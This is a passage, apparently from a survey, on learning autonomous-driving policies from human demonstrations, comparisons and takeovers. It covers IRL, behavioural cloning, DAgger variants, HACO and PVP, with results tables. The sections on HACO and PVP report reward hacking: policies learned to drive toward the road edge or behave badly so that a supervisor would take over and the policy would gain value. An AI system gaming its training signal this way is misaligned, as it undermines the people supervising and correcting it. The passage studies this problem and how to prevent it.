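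This seems to contradict Skalse and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions. Villin and colleagues define the reward by the state and the action alone, so it cannot depend on how the action turns out, which rules out the wet road example. They also assume that the program knows the relevant features and how noisy the expert is. If the expert does worse than assumed, the guarantee loosens accordingly. The approach suits a driving simulator, where each demonstration takes up a person's time but an engineer can change the road surface or the length of an obstruction in seconds. It suits a test fleet less well, because engineers can't control the traffic there.

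Other researchers try to model human error better. Standard IRL assumes that a driver looks ahead indefinitely. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that people look only a short way ahead and that the distance depends on the situation. They train several policies on the same reward, summed over a different number of steps for each policy. They also fit a network that sets how much weight each policy gets in a given state.

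The researchers tested their model on recordings of 47 people playing a highway overtaking game. Players scored points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed, and a round ended if they crashed, ran out of fuel or passed every car. The model looked 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. In four traffic scenarios left out of training, it predicted 71.8% of the players' actions, compared with 62.9% for standard AIRL. In a similar game about crossing a road on foot, with 52 players, it predicted 64.7%, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL.

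These gains are substantial, but they don't show that the inferred reward is closer to the true one. Kim and colleagues report that it is consistent with the reward from standard AIRL, so the improvement came from the description of how people plan. Limited foresight is an assumption about people, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say one must make to infer a reward from behavior, though laboratory studies of planning independently support it.

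The simplest remedy is to restrict the weights in advance. Requiring *a* and *b* to be nonnegative rules out a driver who dislikes saving time, but still allows *a* = 0 and *a* = 1. An engineer's rough guess at the weights could narrow the range further, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence.

### Rewards from comparisons

People can also judge drives that they have not driven. A program shows somebody two short drives, asks which is better, and fits a reward to the answers. Skalse and colleagues give the usual model of such answers, in which *G* is the return of a drive and β measures how reliable the person is:

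P(A preferred to B) = exp(β*G*(A)) / (exp(β*G*(A)) + exp(β*G*(B)))

With β = 1, the person prefers a drive that is one point better 73% of the time, and one that is two points better 88% of the time. We can therefore infer the size of a difference, as well as its direction, from how often the person chooses each drive. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model, unlimited comparisons between drive fragments of any length determine every reward except those for impossible events. If the person never made a mistake, the answers would only give the order of the drives, which would leave the rewards much less certain. The result requires people to make mistakes at exactly the rate in the formula, which is unlikely, and to compare each pair many times, which is tedious.

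In 2017, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to learn more from a limited number of questions: generate each pair of simulated drives so that the answer eliminates as many of the remaining weights as possible. In the van example, suppose that a program considers *a* = 0, *b* = 2.2 and *a* = 1, *b* = 7.2 equally likely. Asking about passing to save 5 seconds is useless, because both sets of weights predict the same answer. If the program asks about saving 20 seconds instead and the person prefers to pass, the probability that *a* = 1 rises from 50% to 91%. If the person prefers to wait, *a* = 0 becomes practically certain.

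People can answer comparison questions without anyone driving dangerously, so the comparisons can cover near misses that rarely appear in recordings. This approach still requires training a policy on the fitted reward, which creates opportunities for reward hacking. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### How people want to be driven

A reward inferred perfectly from a person's driving might still be the wrong one for that person's car. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want a car that drives as they do. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, such as merging, overtaking a slowing car and turning left at a junction. On a later day, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive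 one and a defensive one.

To keep participants from recognising their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, smoothed out the wobbles caused by the simulator's sensitive steering, and never mentioned "driving style" to them. To compare styles, they computed a defensiveness score from measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through turns.

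On average, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and nine of the fifteen chose a different style from their own in at least one task. Yet on each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they *believed* was closest to theirs, though between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style they took for their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style.

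The preference for caution was statistically significant in only two of the four test tasks. In another, participants changed lanes behind a slowing car and then moved back. Several had driven more defensively than the car's defensive style, and the styles they chose were on average more aggressive than their own. One participant, shown a recording of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

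The experiment was small, and participants could not feel the braking or the turns because the simulator did not move. They chose among only four styles and may not have wanted any of them. The statistical test counted each person's preferred styles in each task as separate data points, about 60 in all, although one person's choices are unlikely to be independent.

A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports the same conclusion. Most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to the traffic. They also had trouble recognising their own style and generally rated it significantly lower than the passive one. The Leeds drivers' preference for a familiar speed and lane position is compatible with this if people also want more caution around other vehicles, but none of the studies tested that directly.

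IRL infers a reward from demonstrations of how a person drives, but that person may want something else as a passenger. Someone who passes the van with four seconds to spare may be comfortable only because they are driving. More recordings of their driving won't show how long a gap they want when the car drives itself. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car needs other kinds of input from its users, such as their reactions as passengers. Since preferences changed from task to task, a single setting between cautious and aggressive would probably not be enough.

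## Copying a driver's actions and correcting them by takeover

Behavioural cloning skips the reward and trains a network to predict the driver's recorded actions. Researchers were already using it for lane keeping in the 1980s. Training minimises the average error over all recorded steps, usually in one of two forms:

squared error = (π(*s*) − *a*)²

log loss = −log π(*a* | *s*)

The choice of loss can matter behind the parked van. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered out by 10 degrees and the other half kept the wheel straight and waited. The squared error is lowest at 5 degrees, which may take the car into the corner of the van. With the log loss, a network that outputs a probability for each possible action can give each of the two actions 50%.

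### Errors that grow with the length of the drive

A network can copy a driver almost perfectly on the recordings and still drive badly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how badly. Let *T* be the number of steps in a drive, and let ε be the average probability that the copy picks a different action from the driver in the states the driver visited. If a bad step costs at most 1 point, then

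cost of the copy ≤ cost of the driver + *T*²ε

A one-minute drive at ten steps a second has *T* = 600 steps. If a copy of the driver errs on average once in 10,000 steps and its errors have no lasting effect, it makes an average of 0.06 bad steps per drive. The bound allows an average of 36. The copy can reach this figure if all its errors fall on the first step. The same error rate then means a 6% chance of a wrong start, and a car that never recovers drives badly for all 600 steps. If the errors are spread evenly and the car still never recovers, the average is about 18. A ten-minute drive is ten times as long, but its bound is a hundred times as high, at 3,600 of the 6,000 steps.

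The cause is distribution shift, which makes each error likely to lead to another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. They trained a simple controller on a person's steering, and it kept falling off the track however many laps they added to the training data. The laps were nearly identical, and few showed how to recover. In a Mario game, the expert was a program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the controller trained to copy it often got stuck against one. A car that has stopped a metre behind the parked van would have the same problem if every recorded driver had started to pull out 20 metres back.

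Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with the log loss can make the error grow in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². Their result assumes that the driver always does the same thing in the same state, that one network handles every step, and that some setting of the network would reproduce the driver exactly. Real drivers vary in what they do in the same state, and for them the error can still grow with *T*².

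Steering makes the problem worse because it is continuous. A network can exactly match a driver's choice between four buttons, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can then grow exponentially, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. If a deviation grew by 1% per step, at ten steps per second, one millimetre would become 39 centimetres after a minute and about 150 metres after two.

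Their proof uses two worlds that cannot be distinguished using the recordings. The expert's corrections for one world would destabilise the other. The result holds for any smooth, deterministic policy trained only on recordings, so inferring a reward from those recordings doesn't avoid it. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) can avoid it, as can policies whose randomness depends on the situation, such as diffusion models. Sufficiently varied recordings also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies. The proof concerns a constructed worst case, so the problem may be less severe on ordinary roads.

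### Labelling the states the learner visits

Ross and Bagnell's co-authored follow-up introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing examples:

1. Record a person driving and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy drive, and store the states it visits.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

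Ross and colleagues show that the bound becomes

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the driver + *u**T*ε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and *u* is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert drives from then on. If an expert can always recover within a second, *u* is about 10, and the one-minute drive has at most 0.6 extra bad steps instead of 36. If the car has pulled out 30 metres in front of an oncoming vehicle, even an expert may be unable to recover. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. On the kart track, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each.

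Step 3 is easy for a program but awkward for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the car responds. In the simplest version of DAgger, the person's steering has no effect on the car. Another version makes a weighted random choice at each step between the person's action and the policy's. This makes the wheel seem to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. In both versions, a half-trained policy drives the car at least some of the time. Labelling afterwards is safer but tedious. Thirty seconds at 20 steps a second means 600 labels, as Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, and the person has to guess the right action for each one.

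### HG-DAgger

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person takes over when the policy gets into danger and drives without interference until the car is safe again. The system records the observation and the human action at each step of the takeover, adds them to the original demonstrations, and retrains the policy with the ordinary cloning loss. It discards every step that the policy drove, including the seconds that led to the takeover.

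The system also records the policy's "doubt" whenever the person takes over. The policy consists of several networks, and doubt measures how much their outputs differ. Kelly and colleagues set a warning threshold at the average doubt from the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, drives that began with doubt above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as drives that began below it.

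In the driving test, a real car had to weave around simulated stationary cars, placed about every 30 metres in one lane or the other of a two-lane, one-way road. Each method started from 10,000 recorded steps and then received up to 10,000 more. In roughly a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions. The test was also easier than passing the parked van, because there was no oncoming traffic.

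### Intervention weighted regression

Mandlekar and colleagues keep the steps that HG-DAgger discards. Without them, they argue, retraining can change the policy so much that it starts making different mistakes. Their method, intervention weighted regression, stores the human steps and the policy's own steps separately, draws equally large batches from both, and minimises

(π(*s*ₕ) − *a*ₕ)² + (π(*s*ₚ) − *a*ₚ)²

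where h marks a human step and p a policy step. If the person drives 10% of the time, each human step counts nine times as much as a policy step.

They tested the method on two simulated robot-arm tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. They did not test it on driving, which they consider relatively forgiving because many steering angles keep a car on the road. Each method started with 30 demonstrations and later received about the same amount of additional human data.

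| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

These success rates are for the best saved version of each policy, so they somewhat overstate how well all four perform. The gain comes mainly from how the method uses the data. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied the method to the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, it again reached 87.3%.

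When used for driving, the method can teach the policy to repeat its own mistakes. If the policy pulls out in front of an oncoming car and the supervisor takes over a second later, ten steps of pulling out enter the data as examples to copy. The supervisor's steps outweigh them but don't mark them as wrong. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) make the same criticism in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*.

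### Expert Intervention Learning

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also learn from the steps without a takeover, but don't copy the actions in them. They assume that the supervisor considers some actions in some states good enough and takes over as soon as the car does anything else. So if the supervisor doesn't take over, the policy's action was acceptable, even if the supervisor would have chosen a different one.

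Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, expresses this as a constraint on a value function, *Q*. *Q* is a cost, so the car picks the action with the lowest *Q*. *B* is the highest cost that counts as good enough.

| What happened | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy drove and nobody took over | *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *B* | max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *B*) |
| The policy drove and a takeover soon followed | *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *B* | max(0, *B* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)) |
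| The person drove | *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *Q*(*s*, *a*′) for every other action *a*′ | sum over *a*′ of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)) |

Training minimises the sum of these losses, with a weight λ on the last one. Spencer and colleagues set *B* to 0 and λ to 1.

Suppose the car is waiting behind the van, the supervisor does nothing, and *Q* for waiting is 0.3. The loss is 0.3, so training lowers *Q* until it reaches 0. After that, the supervisor's inaction has no effect, and passing may still turn out to be better. Intervention weighted regression would instead train the policy to wait again.

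The losses are also all zero if *Q* equals *B* everywhere, although such a value function gives every action the same value. Requiring *Q* to exceed *B* by some margin for bad actions would rule out this solution.

The method uses almost all of the data, but somebody has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, or about three metres of driving, because their controller planned that far ahead. The right number would be different for a supervisor who reacts late. Peng, Liu and Zhou object to this tuning, and to how the method treats each step separately rather than passing information back through time.

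For the driving test, a person supervised a one-tenth-scale car as it learned a sharp right turn. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using learned weights on a few features the researchers had picked, such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. The step counts below show how much driving each method needed before the car stopped colliding, though with the cloned policy it never did.

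| Driver | Human steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Average distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger needed less human driving to learn to avoid collisions, and it kept slightly further from obstacles. But it weaved, probably because most of its data showed a person swerving back to safety. Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy trained only on such recoveries can imitate them well and still keep getting into unsafe situations. Their method drove almost as smoothly as the human.

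In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning also needed the least data. The supervisor was a program that took over whenever the penalty for an action passed a fixed limit, exactly as the method assumes. Human drivers are much less consistent. Even with the program, learning slowed when it intervened too readily or hardly at all.

### Adding a simple safety reward

In 2022, researchers at Waymo and Google tried to make up for missing demonstrations with a reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to maximise

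expected return + λ · average of log π(*a* | *s*) over human driving

The second term is behavioural cloning. The return comes from a reward with only two parts:

*r* = min(*d* − 1, 0) + min(max(*e* − 1, −2), 0)

Here *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and *e* is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative once the car has left the road. The car loses points only when it comes within a metre of either. A parked car with enough space around it gets the highest possible score, so the policy has to learn from the human data that it should move.

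The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth, where a failure means a collision or leaving the road:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with the human |
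|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation (a relative of GAIL) and 55% less often than cloning. In one of these scenes, the imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. Across all scenes, though, adversarial imitation had slightly fewer failures than the combined policy, which also covered less distance.

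Other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined policy, another road user ran into the policy's car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 of 40 for adversarial imitation. Another 7 of the combined policy's failures came from driving in the wrong lane or merging badly, but none of the sampled failures for adversarial imitation did. The reward contained no traffic rules, and the human data evidently didn't supply all of them. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress got the car to drive further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe. They still had to choose these weights and λ by hand. Anchored self-play later used much the same combination of human data and a short reward.

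### Imitation in 2025 and 2026

According to *CRAFT* (2026), most policies that turn camera images directly into a driving plan still learn largely by imitation and are fragile once their own actions affect the images they receive. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that a good score on recordings still doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, even in the newest photorealistic simulators. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) also distinguishes performance on recordings from closed-loop driving, and identifies the range of situations in the demonstrations as the basic limit on cloning. Still, imitation clearly beat self-play in the hardest HUGSIM scenes.

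Some developers now use a program to correct the policy's mistakes. *OPTED* (2026) starts with a policy trained on human driving and lets it drive through reconstructions of real scenes. A teacher policy then labels the states it visits, as in DAgger, which is as easy for a program as labelling while in control of the car. But this teacher learned by reinforcement learning, so any fault in its reward can pass into the labels. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) predicts the paths of vehicles and needs no teacher. It lets the model drift off course, then trains it to move back towards the path that the recorded vehicle took. This presumably works only while the model can still reach that path. For example, if the recorded driver passed a parked van but the model waited behind it, an oncoming car may now block the way.

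*Lao Siji* (2026) combines several of these ideas to retrain openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its data includes 103,000 frames of human driving and the policy's own drives, some of them with a corrected path from a teacher. Other drives have no path to copy, only penalties for plans that conflict with the road edge or other road users. These are added once the policy can follow a route, because a penalty doesn't specify where to go. The final training changed the network's original weights by only 3.9%.

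## Learning a value function from takeovers

Expert Intervention Learning fits a value function to takeovers, but it treats each step independently. Three later methods use temporal-difference learning to pass values from later steps to earlier ones, so one takeover can change how the car learns to drive in the several seconds before it. They are Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO, 2022), Proxy Value Propagation (PVP, 2023) and HAIM-DRL (2024), which extends HACO. Each learns a proxy value function from human actions and takeovers instead of a reward.

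In the formulas below, *a*ₕ is the human action during a takeover and *a*ₚ is the action the policy would have taken at the same moment.

### HACO

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, which stores every step of driving in one replay buffer. Each entry holds the state, the policy's action, whether the human supervisor was driving, the supervisor's action if so, and the next state. The program draws random samples from the buffer to train the policy and two value functions, a proxy value function *Q* and another for takeovers.

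The loss for *Q* has two parts. One applies only to takeover steps:

*Q*(*s*, *a*ₚ) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ)

Reducing this difference raises the value of what the person did and lowers the value of what the policy wanted to do. The other part applies to all steps. It pulls the value of the action that the car carried out towards

γ [*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − α log π(*a*′ | *s*′)]

where *a*′ is an action drawn from the policy in the next state. This is the reward-free update with one extra term, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Li and colleagues added it to keep the driving varied. A car that always did the same thing would rarely reach the states with high proxy values, and those values could not spread to earlier steps.

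The policy then maximises

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − α log π(*a* | *s*) − *Q*ᵢₙₜ(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*ᵢₙₜ is the expected cost of takeovers from this step onwards.

To see what *Q* had learned, Li and colleagues placed the car at many positions on a map and computed the value at each. Values were low near a merging vehicle and traffic cones. In one scene, the car could pass another vehicle on either side. Values were much higher on the right, and the policy also chose that side. They attribute this to a human preference for passing on the right, which nobody had written down as a rule.

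### Takeovers that the car provokes

Without *Q*ᵢₙₜ, reward hacking is possible even though nobody wrote a reward, because the policy can gain value by driving badly. The high values lie in states where the supervisor acted, and the car can reach those states by making a takeover necessary. If it heads for the edge of the road, the supervisor takes over and steers it back. These corrections receive high values, and temporal-difference learning passes most of that value back to the step that headed for the edge.

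In an ablation, Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost from their method. The policy then drove straight at the road boundary. Without a supervisor, its success rate was 0.00, compared with 0.83 for the full method.

Their remedy is to charge for each takeover:

*C* = 1 − cos(angle between *a*ₚ and *a*ₕ)

Each action is treated here as an arrow with two components, steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the policy and the person wanted to go in the same direction and 2 if they wanted opposite things. It applies only to the first step of a takeover, and the second value function spreads it backwards:

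*Q*ᵢₙₜ(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + γ *Q*ᵢₙₜ(*s*′, *a*′)

Suppose the car pulls out from behind the parked van in front of an oncoming vehicle, and the supervisor takes over one second later. The policy would keep steering out and accelerate, while the person steers back and brakes, so the cost is 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, this cost adds about 1.8 to the value ten steps earlier, when the car made its mistake.

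Li and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, but the car never left its starting point. They think this happened because of the timing of takeovers. The policy may already be braking by the time a supervisor reacts, in which case a fixed penalty discourages braking. The cosine cost is close to zero in that case because the policy's and supervisor's actions point the same way. But it ignores how strong the actions are, so it is also zero when the policy brakes too gently and the supervisor has to take over and brake hard.

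The supervisor's habits matter too. When the supervisor took over rarely and then drove for a long time, the success rate was only 0.397.

Li and colleagues ran each of these variants once, with one person. Huang and colleagues later reported the same three ablations for HAIM-DRL, with success rates of 0.02 without the takeover cost, 0.02 with the flat charge and 0.397 with rare takeovers. These results match Li and colleagues' to three decimal places, which would not normally happen in two separate human experiments, so they add less confidence than an independent repetition should. The collapse itself is easier to believe because the formulas predict it.

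### Proxy Value Propagation

Peng and colleagues, including all three of HACO's developers, presented PVP at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. PVP keeps two buffers, one for takeover steps and one for steps the policy drove, and each training update in MetaDrive draws 50 steps from each buffer. With a single buffer, the policy's own steps soon far outnumber the human examples. Peng and colleagues noticed, for instance, that a car would fail to pull away from a standstill even after the supervisor had demonstrated this several times, because pulling away takes only a moment and leaves few steps in the data.

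Whereas HACO only pushes two values apart, PVP gives them fixed targets. The label loss for a takeover step is

(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *a*ₚ) + 1)²

so the human action should have a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1. The temporal-difference loss covers both buffers and contains no reward:

(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′))²

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. A policy network learns to output the action with the highest *Q*. Because a program can't check every possible steering angle to find the maximum, it uses the *Q* of the network's output instead.

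Multiplying out the label loss shows how PVP relates to HACO:

*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ)² + *Q*(*s*, *a*ₚ)² + 2 + 2 [*Q*(*s*, *a*ₚ) − *Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ)]

The expression in square brackets comes from HACO. On its own it has no minimum, because a wider gap always makes it smaller. The squared terms stop the values at +1 and −1. According to Peng and colleagues, this limit matters most when the supervisor uses a gamepad, because people tend to push the stick all the way, and without it the value of such extreme actions keeps rising.

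#### How a label spreads

Suppose the car is waiting behind the van, and the supervisor takes over and passes the van once the road is clear. The first human action has a label of +1. One step earlier, the car was waiting under its own control, so that step has no label. Its target is 0.99 times the highest value in the next state, or 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The target for the step before that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

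| Time before the takeover | Steps | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 s | 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 s | 10 | 0.90 |
| 5 s | 50 | 0.61 |
| 10 s | 100 | 0.37 |

In practice, the value of the human action settles slightly below 1 because the temporal-difference loss also applies to it. Waiting now has a value, although nobody labelled it, because it led to a state where a person knew what to do.

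The −1 does not spread in the same way. The update uses the highest value in the next state, so an action with a value of −1 has no effect on earlier steps if a better one is available. In the late takeover, braking gets +1 and driving on gets −1 when the supervisor finally reacts. The last step of pulling out was a mistake, but it gets a target of 0.99 only because a human-like action, braking, was available next.

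HACO's takeover cost would penalize pulling out here, but PVP has no such cost. Its policy can still learn to stay put if the supervisor reacts sooner another time, or if the network generalizes the −1 to similar states. This follows from the formulas rather than from an experiment, but it suggests that PVP depends on supervisors reacting promptly.

### Why PVP labels values and not rewards

Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to simply give a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones, and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference learning needs to know which state followed an action. The car never carried out the overridden action, so no state followed it, and testing it in front of oncoming traffic would be dangerous. That leaves only the +1. The car then earns a point for every step that the supervisor drives, and in preliminary tests the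 policy learned only to behave badly so that the person would take control.

A reward of one point per step of human driving would give the car a strong incentive to seek long takeovers. Ten seconds of human driving is 100 steps, worth about 63 points after discounting, and the total approaches 100 if the supervisor never hands back control. With a value label, the maximum is 1 however long the supervisor drives, so the car gains no more from a long takeover than from a short one.

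Some incentive remains, because a step that leads into a takeover still gets a value of nearly 1. This incentive doesn't seem to have done much harm in the experiments, since the supervisors had to drive less as training went on.

### Limits on mistakes during training

PVP's bound on violations of the person's intention, given earlier, is (κ + εψ)/(1 − γ), with κ for missed takeovers, ε for the supervisor's own errors and ψ for the human share of steps. Li and colleagues had derived a similar bound for HACO, on the expected discounted number of unsafe actions:

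[ε + κ + γε²*K* / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

*K* is the size of the set of actions that would not trigger a takeover, so it measures how much freedom the supervisor allows. With the error rates from the earlier example, HACO's bound is about 3 + 4*K*, compared with 1.6 for PVP. If steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, *K* can be as large as 4, which makes HACO's bound about 19.

HACO's proof also has a gap, because it replaces the policy's probability density with 1, which is valid only if the density never exceeds 1. The density easily exceeds 1 when the policy is concentrated on a narrow range of steering angles. HAIM-DRL reuses this proof. PVP's proof avoids the problem by averaging over the states the car visits.

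PVP's bound falls as the human share falls, but only if κ stays the same. Peng and colleagues list constant attention among their assumptions, but a supervisor who has had nothing to do for twenty minutes may well miss more mistakes.

### The comparison in MetaDrive

The PVP paper compares all these approaches in MetaDrive, with supervisors using a keyboard and tests on scenes not used in training. PPO, SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, trained here on the simulator's hand-designed reward. PVP builds on TD3. HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression are the takeover-based cloning methods from the previous section.

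| Method | Human steps | All steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| TD3 | – | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| SAC with a limit on crashes | – | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | – | – | 2.17 | 0.07 |
| GAIL | 30,000 | 2,000,000 | 25,900 | 1.31 | 0 |
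| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 0.857 |

PVP needed just over an hour of driving, with the supervisor at the controls for about 24 minutes. SAC reached a similar success rate after 25 times as many steps and 36 times as many crashes. Those crashes harm no one in a simulator, but they would rule out training SAC with a person on board.

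The difference in success rate between PVP and SAC is too small to be meaningful, given that SAC's rate had a standard deviation of 0.18 across its five runs and PVP's had one of 0.04. PVP therefore learned to drive about as well as SAC, but much faster and more safely.

PVP had more crashes per test drive than SAC or TD3. The success rate doesn't reflect this, because a drive counts as successful if the car arrives, even if it hits something on the way. With a gamepad, PVP's success rate was higher, at 0.92, but it had 1.31 crashes per drive. The simulator counts every time step in contact as a crash, so a long scrape counts several times. Even so, the person who recorded the demonstrations had only 0.39 crashes per drive.

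Behavioural cloning did badly even though it was trained on 30,000 steps from a person who reached the destination in 97% of drives. Distribution shift is the likely reason, and it would also explain why the takeover methods did better with less human data.

Peng and colleagues tested every saved version of each policy and reported the best one, so all the success rates are somewhat optimistic. The supervisors also knew how the software computes success, so they could raise scores by teaching the car to do what the test measures, whereas the cloning data had to cover everything in advance. The results for HG-DAgger, intervention weighted regression and HACO have no standard deviations, so they appear to come from single runs. The figures for SAC and PPO are identical to those in the HACO paper, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about reinforcement learning.

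### CARLA and the supervisors' opinions

In CARLA, the policies received a simplified overhead image of the road, and the supervisors used a steering wheel. The takeover methods trained for 24,000 steps, or 40 minutes of driving.

| Method | Human steps | Route completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1 million steps | – | 24% | 0 |
| TD3, 1 million steps | – | 11% | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 5,000 | 42% | 0.20 |
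| HG-DAgger | 6,800 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 5,700 | 69% | 0.60 |
| HACO | 4,800 | 52% | 0.40 |
| PVP | 6,600 | 92% | 0.73 |

PVP's lead over intervention weighted regression is smaller here than in MetaDrive, and the test took place in the training town. PPO's zero also needs some caution, because in the HACO paper PPO succeeded in 35% of drives in a CARLA town it had never seen, after only half as many steps. HACO had the same success rate there after 8,000 steps, with about a seventh of the crashes. Reinforcement learning's performance in CARLA evidently depends on the set-up, but in both papers it needed far more driving than the takeover methods.

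PVP also learned a highway task in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes, with 1,200 human steps. TD3 needed 15 times as many steps to do as well.

Peng and colleagues asked their five supervisors to rate four of the methods from 1 to 5. The supervisors were all students in their twenties with a driving licence and experience of video games.

| Method | Did what I intended | Learned well | Free of stress |
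|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

HACO's low score for stress probably comes from its randomness. A policy that picks actions at random within a range makes the car twitch, and the supervisor has to watch it constantly. PVP always picks the action with the highest value. When Peng and colleagues gave PVP a random policy in CARLA, the supervisors reported that the car kept swerving. They drove almost twice as many steps themselves, and the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.20.

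### Removing parts of PVP and restoring the reward

Several other ablations suggest that PVP needs most of its parts. Its success rate in MetaDrive fell from 0.857 to 0.22 without the temporal-difference loss. Removing that loss left labels only on takeover steps, so this is the best evidence that spreading values through time helps. In CARLA, the rate fell to 0.33 both when the researchers stopped drawing equally from the two buffers and when they discarded the policy's own steps. It was 0.27 with a loss like HACO's, which doesn't limit the values. These too appear to be single runs.

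Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered the success rate to 0.755 in MetaDrive and 0.47 in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. That is plausible, given the errors in such rewards, but the reward's scale is a simpler explanation. MetaDrive's reward gives about one point per metre. At 10 metres per second and ten steps a second, the return from steady driving approaches 100, while the label loss pulls the same network towards 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the reward, the two losses conflicted even if the reward matched what people want.

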